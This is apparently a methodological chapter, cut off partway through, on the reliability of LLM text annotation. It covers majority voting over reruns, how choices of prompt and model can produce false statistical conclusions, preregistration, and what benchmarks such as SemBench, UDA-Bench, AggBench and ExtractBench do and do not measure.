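With several replies per report, the obvious next step is to take the most common one. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends this as a way to smooth out random fluctuations. Whether it makes an answer more accurate depends on how often the model gets that particular report wrong. For a yes-or-no question with independent runs:

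| Chance that one run is wrong | Vote of five is wrong | Vote of eleven is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 16% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 99.97% |

A majority vote across repeated runs moves each report towards the answer the model gives most often. Suppose the model wrongly accepts each of 1,000 reports 60% of the time. A single run produces about 600 false alarms, a vote of five about 683 and a vote of eleven about 754. If the model wrongly accepts each report 30% of the time, a vote of five cuts the false alarms from about 300 to about 163.

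Each of the 500 coin-flip reports is still a coin flip after the vote, so the standard deviation of the count remains 11. Averaging the counts from five separate runs would reduce it to 5. An analyst who wants a total should therefore average the runs, and one who needs a list could record the share of yes votes beside each report to distinguish a 3–2 result from a 5–0 one.

More votes bring diminishing returns. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 about 87% of the time, and it took 11 verdicts to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, even 50 were not enough to reach 95%. These percentages measure agreement with the model's own majority, so a perfect match would show only that the majority verdict had stabilized. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347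 to 0.365, because most of the variation came from sources other than the repeats.

Rerunning a model measures its variance but not its bias. In the multiple-choice tests, Mixtral 8x7B gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on 29% of the questions. Its answers to those questions barely varied between runs, and a majority vote would get all of them wrong.

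## Experiments that vary the prompt and the model

Reruns keep the prompt and the model fixed. Two engineers counting the stuck valves independently would probably write different prompts and might pick different models. Each engineer's count might change little from run to run even if the two counts were far apart.

### Choices made before any result exists

An engineer has to settle at least these points before the first call, and could defend either option in each row.

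| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A large hosted model | A smaller one on the company's own computers |
| Wording | "Does it describe a valve that stuck?" | "Did a valve fail to open or close?" |
| Definition | Count suspected faults | Count only confirmed faults |
| Examples in the prompt | None | Three reports with the right answer |
| Temperature | 0 | 1 |
| Reports per prompt | One | Ten |
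| Parsing | Accept only "yes" or "no" | Look for "yes" anywhere in the reply |
| Refusals and unusable replies | Count as "no" | Try once more, then drop the report |

Researchers use the term "analyst degrees of freedom" for the choices an analyst can make in setting up an analysis. Three models, five prompt wordings, two definitions, two temperatures and three rules for unusable replies already give 180 configurations. Readers often can't tell which configuration an analyst used. *OLAF* (2025), a framework for labelling with language models in software engineering research, notes that studies sometimes leave out the prompt, the model version or the settings.

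Even how a system handles unusable replies can create a finding. Suppose Plant 4 and Plant 7 each have 1,000 reports, 40 of which describe a stuck valve, and the model correctly labels every report it can process. It fails on 5% of Plant 4's reports and half of Plant 7's, perhaps because Plant 7's are longer. If the system counts failures as "no", it counts 38 stuck-valve reports at Plant 4 and 20 at Plant 7. If it drops the failed reports, it finds a rate of 4% at both plants.

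Statisticians call a related problem p-hacking. To test whether two groups differ, an analyst computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. By convention, a result is "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. An analyst who tries enough tests, subgroups and control variables will eventually get a significant result by chance. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) examines such choices by having a language model analyse one dataset on immigration and welfare while playing researchers with opposing beliefs. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already in a country mostly reached negative conclusions, while those that used the number arriving tended towards positive ones.

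Those researchers all worked from the same data, but an analyst who changes the prompt changes the labels, which are the data for every later test. A reader who checks the statistics against the published labels will therefore find nothing wrong. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) add in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that rerunning the published configuration may reproduce the result even if the analyst chose the configuration for that result. An analyst can also combine the two kinds of freedom by choosing first among prompts and then among tests.

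### The LLM hacking study

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often these choices lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto leans economically left or right. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models, which ranged from versions of Llama and Gemma with about 1 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each task had five to seven prompts, some from earlier research and some paraphrased by another model.

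The researchers then split each dataset into two groups, for example Conservative and Labour manifestos, and tested whether a label was significantly more common in one group. They tested 2,361 such hypotheses with the human labels and again with each configuration's labels. They call it "LLM hacking" when a configuration's labels lead to a different conclusion from the human labels, whether or not anyone intended it.

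They distinguish four types of error. In these examples, each plant again has 1,000 reports.

| Error | True stuck valves, Plants 4 and 7 | Model's counts | Conclusion from the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I (false positive) | 25 and 25 | 45 and 25 | Plant 4 has more, though there is no difference |
| Type II (missed effect) | 40 and 20 | 38 and 25 | No significant difference |
| Type S (wrong sign) | 40 and 20 | 25 and 45 | Plant 7 has more |
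| Type M (wrong magnitude) | 40 and 20 | 60 and 20 | Plant 4 has more, but the gap is twice its true size |

### How often the conclusions were wrong

GPT-4o had the lowest overall risk, at 31%. Where the human labels showed no difference, it produced a false positive 26% of the time. Where they did show one, it missed the difference 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The overall risk is the average of the 26% and the combined 36%, and it doesn't count errors in the size of a difference. Several other large models came within two percentage points of GPT-4o. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, only slightly below the 53% from assigning labels at random.

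Even when the models detected an effect, their estimates of its size were often wrong. The average error ranged from 41% to 77%, depending on the model. GPT-4o's estimates were within 10% of the true size for only 2.7% of the effects it correctly identified.

The risk also varied by task, from as low as 5% for recognising humour to above 65% for some models on political ideology, factuality and the framing of issues. High accuracy did not guarantee a low risk. On one task, based on essays by 11-year-olds, some configurations had an F1 of 93% but drew the wrong conclusion half the time. A few errors can create a false difference between groups if they fall mostly on one group, as with the two plants whose specificities differed.

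Baumann and colleagues calculated the 31% by giving equal weight to every task, and to comparisons with and without a true difference, so it is not the share of all tests that were wrong. The residual error in one of their regressions implies that this share was about 18%.

An analyst who wants a particular result can search for a configuration that produces it. In 94.4% of the comparisons with no true difference, at least one configuration gave a false positive. In 98.1% of the comparisons with a true difference, at least one configuration hid it, and in 68.3% at least one reversed it. This search covered roughly 90 to 126 configurations per task, including some with very weak models. With only the seven strongest models, an analyst could still produce a false positive in 69.7% of cases and hide a true difference in 68.1%.

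In about 30% of the comparisons with no true difference, none of the 35 or more configurations of strong models gave a false positive. If each configuration had erred independently at its average rate of about 27%, almost every such comparison would have had at least one false positive. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain comparisons, and trying several strong configurations can help an analyst identify those comparisons.

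### What predicted a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues ran a regression on 1.4 million results to see what predicted an error.

| Predictor | Share of the explained variance |
|---|---|
| Whether there was a significant difference | 56.6% |
| Task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
| F1 | 7.7% |
| Model | 2.5% |
| Whether the prompt included examples | 0.1% |
| Whether the prompt was detailed or brief | 0.01% |

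All the predictors together explained only 15.4% of the variance in whether a conclusion was right, so F1 accounts for about 1.2% of the total variance.

Results near the significance threshold are fragile because changing a single label can change whether they are significant. With 1,000 reports from each plant, 34 stuck valves at one and 20 at the other give a p-value of 0.053, while 35 and 20 give 0.040. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the risk of a false positive approached 70%. An analyst doesn't have the p-value from human labels, but errors were also most common when the p-value from the model's own labels was close to 0.05. Error rates were still substantial further from 0.05, so even a very small p-value doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is correct.

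The tiny shares for prompts are consistent with how easy manipulation was. Suppose an analyst can choose among five prompt wordings for 100 questions about the reports, and each wording gives the wrong answer to a different 20 questions. Every wording is wrong 20% of the time, so knowing which one was used doesn't help predict an error. Yet every question has one wording that gets it wrong, so an analyst who wanted a wrong answer could always get it by choosing that wording.

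The regression also included only two features of each prompt, so it could not detect the effect of a particular phrase. It held F1 constant too, which hides any effect a prompt has by changing accuracy. The best and worst prompts for a model differed by more than 10 percentage points of F1 on average. A general rule such as "always include examples" would therefore help little, but the wording can still determine the answer to a particular question.

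### Weaknesses of the study

Baumann and colleagues treat human labels as the truth. They removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which makes the labels cleaner, but the remaining texts are probably easier to label than those in a real collection. They could not apply this filter to the many tasks that had only one annotator per text.

Each conclusion also counts as either right or wrong, so a p-value of 0.051 instead of 0.049 is an error. The researchers therefore tested whether the effects estimated from the model's labels and from human labels differed significantly. They did in 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model. But they also did in 21% to 28% of the correct conclusions, which the overall risk counts as successes.

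About half of the comparisons used real attributes such as the author's gender. The others split texts by keyword, by length or at random. Nobody would study some of these splits in practice, and a keyword might directly influence the model's label, so the error rates for a typical research question could be higher or lower than those reported.

The study used models that are now old, including a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and limited each reply to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning before the answer. It therefore can't show how often a 2026 model that reasons at length would lead to a wrong conclusion.

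### Tests with newer models

Thomas and colleagues tested 20 newer models, from GPT-5 Chat (August 2025) to Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), with 11 configurations and two questions. For the first question, the models judged whether a person or an AI wrote each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews date from 2020, before the public had access to such models, so any "AI" label is presumably a false positive.

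Most configurations flagged two reviews or fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged none when it received one review per prompt, but 11 to 13 when it received ten at a time. An analyst might combine reviews like this simply to save money. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged none in any configuration, although zero out of 100 is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3%, or 3,000 false alarms in 100,000 documents.

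For the second question, the models read what a person had eaten on two consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. Thomas and colleagues counted a configuration as hacked if it chose the second day for at least 53% of the 100 pairs. This threshold is low, since random guessing would reach it in about 31% of runs, and the researchers say a significant result requires 59%. Of 184 usable results in their data, 44 reached 53% but only two reached 59%, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The newer models therefore rarely produced a significant false result on this question, though the search covered only 11 configurations, far fewer than Baumann's.

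Estimated effect sizes can still depend heavily on the model. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) repeats published studies with eight older open models as the annotators. In one study, the estimated effect of a teaching method on science writing ranged from 0.11 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.22 with Gemma 3 27B. All the models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling can't explain the gap.

### Measuring prompt stability

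*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) defines prompt stability as how consistently a model labels texts when an analyst repeats a prompt or replaces it with one that means the same. Rerun variance covers the first part. For the second, *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends writing several paraphrases, running them on a subset of the texts and comparing the labels with a measure such as Krippendorff's alpha:

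> α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, which makes it more informative than the percentage of matching labels when a condition is rare. Suppose two wordings each accept 2,000 of 100,000 reports, but only 1,000 reports are on both lists. The wordings agree on 98% of all reports, but the 2% disagreement is about half of the 3.92% expected by chance, so alpha is only 0.49.

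Labels that stay the same across prompts can still be wrong, as can labels that stay the same across reruns. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) distinguishes stability from correctness in a test with 20 equivalent prompts for classifying questions by the type of answer they call for. Within one group of these prompts, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 63% to 81%. An analyst could have learned that the wording mattered by measuring agreement between the prompts, but would have needed correct labels to find the 81% prompt.

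Some tasks give much more stable results. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), models predicted people's ratings of an experience from their written survey comments. Across four combinations of prompt and model, the predictions for 93.5% of 9,961 sessions differed by at most one point. Predictions tended to be more stable when the text was clearer. A one-point difference could still matter if an analyst used a cutoff to sort customers into satisfied and dissatisfied.

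### Reporting many configurations

An analyst can run the whole analysis with every reasonable configuration and report all the results. This method, called multiverse analysis, shows whether disagreements between prompts change the final result, which a stability score doesn't show. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a study of German politicians. The original study used one model, DeepSeek-V3, and found that politicians from left-leaning parties more often signalled "communion", a personality trait related to warmth and cooperation.

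Linde and colleagues tried 960 combinations of labelling methods, samples and statistical models. The labelling methods included four language models that they ran themselves. Most of the estimates pointed in the same direction as the original result, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3 gave much lower estimates than the other methods. With a smaller sample that had the same number of sentences from each party, most of the results were no longer significant.

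The analysis also found failures that would not show in a single published result. The language model Teuken gave no usable label for more than half of the sentences, while Gemma 3 failed on fewer than 1%. The failures were spread unevenly across the parties, so dropping those sentences could distort the comparison between parties, as the unusable replies did in the example of the two plants.

*IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes between reading a multiverse analysis for its estimates, such as the smallest and largest, and reading it for the choices that produced them. The second is more useful in the stuck-valve example. If the counts range from 900 to 2,900, the engineers need to know whether the difference comes from the model, the prompt's wording or the decision to include suspected faults.

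The result of a multiverse analysis depends on which options the analyst includes. A fragile finding can look robust if the analysis includes a thousand nearly identical prompts, and a few bad models can make a sound finding look doubtful. Linde and colleagues recommend separate analyses for options that change the question. For example, counting suspected faults is a different task from counting confirmed ones, so a gap between the two totals is not evidence that the model is unreliable.

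### Committing to the choices in advance

Because the set of configurations is itself a choice, Linde and colleagues recommend preregistering it, which means publishing the plan before running the analysis. Baumann and colleagues likewise recommend preregistering the configurations and reporting the results of all of them, so that an analyst can't keep only the convenient ones. (They also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk.)

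Ordinary preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. With a released model, an analyst can secretly try many prompts and then "preregister" the one that gave the desired result. Thomas and colleagues also think multiverse reporting does not adequately protect against p-hacking. They propose that analysts preregister the full configuration and a rule for choosing the model, then run the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. For the models they considered, the median wait would have been about 10 days.

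In their tests, configurations that passed the bar for hacking on one model also passed it on the next in 26% of cases for the peer reviews and 27% for the food diaries. Among all the food diary results, 24% passed, so passing on one model barely raised the chance of passing on the next, as one would expect if most of these "hacks" were due to chance. Among all the peer review results, only 12% passed, so some of those configurations do seem to mislead more than one model.

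Waiting for a new model prevents an analyst from tuning a prompt to the quirks of an existing one, but it doesn't protect against mistakes that old and new models share, such as wrongly concluding that a valve stuck whenever a report mentions a valve inspection.

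## Benchmarks that compare systems with ground truth

An analyst needs the right answers to find mistakes that all the models and prompts share. A benchmark is a fixed set of documents and questions with an answer key, called the ground truth, so anyone can run a system on it and compute a score. The key can contain mistakes, so a system may lose marks for a correct answer or gain marks for making the same mistake as the key.

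### Reusing labels that people have already made

SemBench, the benchmark of Lao and colleagues, builds its answer key by replacing the model's judgements with existing human labels, which is cheaper than collecting new ones. It has 55 queries in five scenarios: film reviews, wildlife photographs and recordings, an online fashion shop, damaged cars, and questions about Wikipedia tables, texts and images. Most of the data, including the labels, come from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets.

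LOTUS, Palimpzest, ThalamusDB and BigQuery were all tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Because the model was the same, the differences between systems come mainly from their prompts and the shortcuts they use to make fewer model calls.

| Kind of result | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| List | F1 | Which items are on the list |
| Count or sum | 1/(1 + relative error) | How far the figure is from the true one |
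| Ranking | Spearman's rank correlation | The position of each item in the order |
| Groups | Adjusted Rand index | Whether each pair of items is together or apart, corrected for chance |

A perfect result scores 1 on every measure, but some bad results also score well. A count that is too low never scores below 0.5, because its relative error cannot exceed 1. If the true count of stuck valves is 1,000, a system that reports zero has a relative error of 1 and scores 0.5. A filter that finds 980 of them but reports 2,960 because of false alarms scores 0.34.

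The adjusted Rand index does not depend on the names of the groups, so a model that labelled every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive" would score 1. Similarly, a model that rated every review one star too high would still have a perfect rank correlation.

### What the SemBench scores show

These are the average scores by operator. Each row covers only queries that every system with that operator could run.

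| Operator | LOTUS | Palimpzest | ThalamusDB | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Join | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Extraction and similar tasks | 0.81 | 0.76 | Not supported | 0.82 |
| Ranking | 0.58 | 0.60 | Not supported | 0.61 |
| Classification | 0.76 | 0.73 | Not supported | 0.79 |

Shortcuts reduce the quality of joins. Palimpzest calls the model for every pair, at an average of $3.29 per query. LOTUS first discards pairs with dissimilar embeddings, which lowers the cost to $2.74 but loses some true matches. ThalamusDB puts ten rows from each table into one prompt and has the model find all the matches at once. It costs $0.14 per query and has the lowest score.

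The averages for whole scenarios are harder to compare, because the systems did not all run the same queries. On the wildlife data, LOTUS averages 0.95 and the other three systems average 0.40 to 0.53, but LOTUS ran only four of the ten queries because it cannot process sound. On those four, the others average about 0.6, and most of LOTUS's remaining lead comes from one query on which it scored 1 and they all scored 0.

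ThalamusDB leads on film reviews in the same way, with 0.82 against BigQuery's 0.75. It has no ranking operator, so it skipped two queries, including one on which no other system scored above 0.44. BigQuery averages 0.79 on the eight queries that both systems ran.

Each system's average score in a scenario barely changed over five runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.03. Scores on individual queries can vary more. For example, if one query out of ten has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other nine never change, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

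Lao and colleagues also ran the scenarios at half to eight times the usual size, which cost almost $10,000 in model calls. As the data grew, all the systems' scores fell in the fashion and Wikipedia scenarios, which rely on joins between large tables. Going from 200 to 400 rows in one of those joins raised the number of pairs from 40,000 to 160,000. A likely reason for the lower scores is that false pairs multiplied faster than true ones.

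Scores held steady in the car scenario, which has filters and classifications but no model-run joins, even at 157,376 rows. This supports the idea that judging documents one at a time need not get less accurate as a collection grows. Scores rose on some wildlife queries, including one that asks which cities have both zebras and impalas. A system only has to recognise one picture of each animal per city, so more pictures give it more chances. Counts don't benefit in this way, because every missed picture lowers the total.

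### What existing labels leave out

Whoever labeled the data decided what counted as a "positive" review or a "damaged" car, so a system can lose marks for a defensible reading of an ambiguous case. The labels may also have been public long enough for a model to have trained on them, which would inflate its scores.

SemBench also hides cases where a model makes more errors on one group than on another. It assigns each wildlife picture to a city at random, so every city has roughly the same mix of clear and blurred pictures. Real cameras differ in position and light, so a model might miss more animals at one site than at another and get the comparison between them wrong. The model would rarely make that mistake on randomly mixed pictures.

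### Filling in the answer tables by hand

Deng and colleagues made a new answer key for their benchmark, UDA-Bench. Six PhD students read documents from five collections and chose 147 fields worth extracting, such as the judge in a court case or the total assets in a company report. Thirty graduate students then filled in the values.

Once the table exists, ordinary code can answer any question about its fields. The researchers wrote query templates and filled them with randomly chosen fields, conditions and values to produce 240 queries. This method covers many combinations with little effort, but nobody may want to ask some of the resulting questions. It also leaves out any question that depends on a field the students did not choose.

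The researchers ran seven systems, including LOTUS, Palimpzest and DocETL, with GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. For queries that only extract fields, accuracy depended heavily on the documents:

| Collection | Average length in tokens | Approximate F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Artists | 789 | 0.85 for almost all systems |
| Basketball | 8,047 | 0.85 for almost all systems |
| Australian court cases | 5,609 | 0.66 for the best systems |
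| Company financial reports | 130,633 | 0.52 for the best systems |
| Healthcare | 10,649 | 0.51 for the best systems |

Length does not explain the whole pattern, because the court cases are shorter on average than the basketball pages. Some court fields require inference, such as whether a judgment was the first in its case. The best systems on the last three collections gave the model whole documents. Systems that selected passages first often missed the relevant one.

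Deng and colleagues conclude that filters are more accurate when the model extracts a field and code tests it than when the model answers yes or no. Their results support this only for the two easier collections, where Palimpzest and two other extract-first systems beat LOTUS. On the harder collections, LOTUS beat many of the extract-first systems. The systems also differ in how much of each document the model sees, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filter design.

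For aggregates and joins, the researchers compared shortcuts rather than all seven systems, using five basketball queries for each. One shortcut grouped passages with similar embeddings and assumed that every passage in a group shared the same value, such as the same team. This saved calls, but the resulting figures had very high relative error. For joins, another shortcut searched one set of documents for each value found in the other. It also saved calls, but it discarded many documents that should have matched.

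### Where human answers depend on models

Some fields required judgement from the annotators too. To find a company's "business cost", they had to decide which costs were relevant, such as raw materials and wages for a carmaker or the purchase and transport of goods for a supermarket. Another careful reader might add up different items, and a system that did so would lose marks.

The annotators also compared their labels with answers from models including DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, then rechecked the labels. This is a good way to catch slips, but it misses any mistake that both the annotator and the models made. It may also shift doubtful labels towards the models' answers. These three models later ranked highest of the five that Deng and colleagues compared on court cases, but the other two were smaller versions of GPT-4.1, so the ranking may reflect ability rather than labels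 that favour the three models.

The healthcare collection depends much more on a model. It has 100,000 documents, too many to label by hand, so a model first sorted them by subject. People then labelled the 6,100 that it classed as about diseases, drugs or medical institutions. The answer key treats all the others as containing no relevant information.

Suppose all 6,100 documents the model found were relevant, but they made up only 95% of the relevant documents. About 320 relevant documents would then have blank entries in the key, and a system that extracted their contents correctly would lose marks. Deng and colleagues attribute the low healthcare scores to systems extracting irrelevant information from documents in other categories. Some of that information may have been relevant, and checking would require reading a sample of the other 93,900 documents.

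### Finding every match in a sparse collection

*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents AggBench, which tests whether a system finds every entity that meets a condition. A typical question is how many datasets researchers use for "multi-hop" question answering, in which the answer requires facts from several places. Of the benchmark's 362 queries about 45 research papers, 100 have a single condition and 262 combine two or three with "and" or "or".

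The researchers split the papers into 4,755 passages and added unrelated documents, which brought the total to 16,294. They removed queries that became too vague in the larger collection. Only 178 of its passages, or 1.09%, contain evidence for the remaining queries, though elsewhere the paper gives the lowest share as 0.85%. These shares are close to the 1% of reports that describe a stuck valve.

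To make the answer key, a model judged every pairing of a query with a passage from the original papers. It discarded many pairs as clear non-matches, and people checked the rest. If 20 datasets match a query but the model misses four, the key contains only 16. A system that finds all 20 then has a count error of 25%, while one that misses the same four has no error.

Zhu and colleagues report that people had to revise only about 10% of the model's labels. This rate is reassuring about the passages people checked, but it doesn't measure errors among those the model discarded. The added documents carry a similar risk, because the researchers kept only those whose wording overlapped moderately with the original papers and assumed that none contained a match.

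They measured the relative error of the count and the share of the relevant passages that the system retrieved. These are some of the results with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Method | Average count error | Relevant passages found |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing without any documents | 177% | 0% |
| Reading the passages most similar to the question | 53% | 0.8% |
| HippoRAG, which links passages in a graph | 46% | 9.2% |
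| DFA, the researchers' own system | 86% | 21.1% |

DFA narrows the collection step by step with keyword searches and can go back if it has discarded too much. It found far more of the evidence than the other methods, but its counts were less accurate than those of a method that found almost none. The correct answers are at most 29 and often five or fewer, so a low guess can be close. In the smaller collection, GPT-4o-mini had a median error of 50% when it guessed without any documents, the same as most of the methods that searched for evidence.

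Count error alone therefore can't show whether a system found the relevant passages. With Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, DFA found 49% of them and had an average count error of 73%. These recall figures may be too high, because any difficult passages that both the screening model and DFA tend to overlook would be missing from the answer key and wouldn't count as misses.

### Taking the answers on which systems agree

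Another way to save human labour is to run several systems and have people settle only the disagreements. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for part of its benchmark of 370 business documents. The documents are of 67 types, from invoices to bankruptcy filings, and each type has a list of fields to extract.

For one group of real documents, the researchers ran systems from different model families. If all the systems gave the same value, it became the candidate answer. If they disagreed because a field's description was ambiguous, the researchers rewrote it. If they disagreed but only one reading was defensible, a reviewer checked the page and decided.

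Suppose three systems each get 5% of values wrong. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only one value in 8,000. But if misleading layouts cause a quarter of each system's errors, and lead all three to make the same mistake, then the systems give the same wrong answer for 1.25% of values, and nobody checks those answers because the systems agree.

Rewriting the descriptions also makes the test easier in one respect, because the researchers added alternative names, hints about location and warnings about similar fields until the systems converged. An analyst's first instruction is rarely that detailed, so an ExtractBench score does not reflect errors caused by vague instructions.

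Another 169 documents are scanned forms. Up to five systems voted on each value, a further model examined the contested ones, and a person then checked every field and accepted or changed the proposed answer. This human check is stronger than agreement between systems alone, but someone who starts from a proposed answer may accept a plausible mistake that they would not have made themselves.

The researchers tested 14 systems in June and July 2026. The scores below are average F1 for extracted values, in percent. Codex and Claude Code are agents that can write and run code while they read a document, whereas Gemini received the whole document in one call.

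| System | Up to 10 pages | 11 to 50 pages | More than 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 69.8 | 27.9 |

The researchers work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, so its first place needs independent confirmation. The fall in Gemini's score is harder to attribute to the choice of documents, because all six models that worked in a single call scored below 10% on tables with more than 1,000 rows. They mostly left out whole records instead of misreading them. A count of the extracted records would therefore be far too low, even if every row in the output were correct.

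An overall average can hide missed values in long documents, because Zhang and colleagues give each document the same weight. For example, a test set might contain nine receipts with ten values each and one list with 10,000 values. A system that reads the receipts perfectly but returns only the first 100 values of the list has an average F1 of about 90%, but it has extracted only 190 of the 10,090 values, or less than 2%. The second figure matters more to an analyst who wants a total over all the records.

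The treatment of blank fields also affects the score. Zhang and colleagues treat an omitted field as a statement that the document gives no value, and they count it as correct if that is true. This is sensible for an analyst who wants blanks left blank, but a system that returns nothing gets some credit on any form with empty fields.

### Writing documents to fit known answers

Researchers can avoid labelling documents by generating them from known answers. For very long lists, Zhang and colleagues took records from real business filings, or invented similar ones, and used code to lay them out in the style of the original filings. Because the code places every value on the page, the answer key is exact even for thousands of rows.

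Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DTBench*, do the same for ordinary prose. They begin with a finished table and have language models write a document that contains its contents. Their benchmark has 120 cases with 8,811 table cells, and it deliberately includes difficulties of these kinds:

| Difficulty | Example from the paper | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Different units | The document says 3,480 in thousands of dollars | 3,480,000 |
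| Calculation | The document lists three share issues, and the table asks for the total | 186,992 |
| Misleading detail | An agreement from August 2019 was amended in December 2020, and the table asks for the original date | August 9, 2019 |
| Missing value | The document describes the graphics hardware of a similar product only | Blank |
| Conflict | Two files give discharge dates of May 20 and June 20, but the patient arrived on June 14 | June 20 |

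This lets researchers see which kinds of difficulty cause errors, which they can rarely tell from a single score on real documents. Guo and colleagues found large differences between models and continuing trouble with reasoning, missing values and conflicting information.

The answer key is correct only if the document contains the table. Guo and colleagues require that a reader be able to recover every value from the document and find no extra rows. They check this with fixed rules where possible and otherwise have a model work through a checklist. If the model that writes the document leaves out a date and the check misses the omission, a system that correctly leaves the date blank will lose marks.

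Invented documents can also be easier to search than real ones. Zhu and colleagues built a second benchmark, SpiderQA, from existing databases. A model wrote a text template for each table, and the researchers filled it with the table's rows. With GPT-4o-mini, HippoRAG found 83% of the relevant passages in SpiderQA but only 9% in AggBench, and DFA found 89% and 21%. SpiderQA has only 48 documents and different questions, so the templates' regular wording may not explain the whole gap. But either system, if tested only on SpiderQA, would have looked much more reliable than it was on the research papers in AggBench.

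Made-up documents also contain only the difficulties someone thought to include. Real incident reports may have handwritten corrections, local nicknames for equipment or a page from another file, which a researcher who hasn't read such reports would not know to add. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by copying the layouts of real filings and turning some clean pages into poor scans.

### Comparing a system with another model or system

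Developers of faster systems often want to show that their systems lose little quality compared with slower ones. *SEMA* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a database system that combines several operators in one call and puts several rows into each prompt. The system can also replace part of an instruction with ordinary code. For example, for the condition "is a valid user review", it can first discard rows whose text is just "nan", a common marker for missing data.

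Qi and colleagues tested SEMA on 20 queries over nine datasets. They report that it ran 2 to 10 times faster than three other systems, with quality competitive with that of LOTUS and Palimpzest. An analyst can use these results to choose between the systems, but not to judge how close a count is to the truth, since systems with equally good scores can still be wrong about many of the same reviews.

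When a reference model produces the answer key, a more accurate system can score lower than a less accurate one. Suppose the reference model is the filter that accepts 2,960 reports, of which 980 describe a stuck valve. A perfect system accepts only the 1,000 reports that do. The answer key marks 980 of those 1,000 as correct, so the system's precision is 98%. But its recall is only 33%, because it finds 980 of the 2,960 reports that the reference model accepted. Its F1 is 0.49, while a system that copied the reference model's answers, including its mistakes, would score 1.

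### Why the scores do not form one ranking

A score of 0.95 on ExtractBench and one of 0.60 on SemBench do not show that the first system is better, because the benchmarks measure different things. Here is what the same filter, with its count of 2,960, would score on several of their measures:

| Measure | Used in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of yes-or-no values that are right | ExtractBench | 0.98 |
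| Share of true matches found | AggBench | 0.98 |
| F1 for the list of accepted reports | SemBench, UDA-Bench | 0.49 |
| Adjusted Rand index for the two groups | SemBench | 0.48 |
| 1/(1 + relative error) for the count | SemBench | 0.34 |
| Relative error of the count | AggBench | 1.96, where 0 is perfect |

Extraction scores also depend on the unit of scoring. ExtractBench scores individual values, and UDA-Bench scores rows. If one of the five values in a row is wrong, 80% of the values are correct, but the row as a whole does not match the answer key.

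Even the ranking of two systems can change between benchmarks. On SemBench's filters, LOTUS scored 0.90 and Palimpzest 0.78. On the filter queries for UDA-Bench's artists and basketball pages, Palimpzest did better than LOTUS. SemBench used Gemini 2.5 Flash and included pictures, while UDA-Bench used GPT-4.1-mini and longer texts. Both results can therefore be correct, but neither shows which system is better at reading incident reports.

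The models tested also differ in age. AggBench's main comparison uses a model from 2024, while ExtractBench includes models from 2026. A low score on AggBench and a high score on ExtractBench may reflect two years of progress in models more than any difference between the tasks. Lao and colleagues call their SemBench results a snapshot and publish updates on the benchmark's website.

An analyst counting something rare most needs to know the specificity, which none of these headline scores gives. Small benchmarks also have too few items to measure it precisely enough. SemBench's wildlife scenario normally has 200 pictures, and a filter that wrongly accepted none of 200 non-matching documents could still wrongly accept roughly 1,500 of the 99,000 incident reports without a stuck valve.

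## Tests of models that check model output

A benchmark score measures errors on labelled documents. A pipeline can also check its own output for errors while it runs, using a validator. A validator is a fixed rule or another model call that accepts, rejects or repairs each answer.

### Rules and model calls

Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, propose a way to write such checks into a database query, based partly on work with Rhode Island Hospital. Here are their main types of check, applied to the incident reports:

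| Check | Example | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The date has the right format and the site is on the company's list | A rule |
| Inclusion or exclusion | The summary leaves out the names of injured workers | A rule if there is a list of names, otherwise a model |
| Grounding | The extracted valve number appears in the report | A rule for copied text, a model for summaries |
| Soundness | The reasons given for a "yes" follow from the report | A model |
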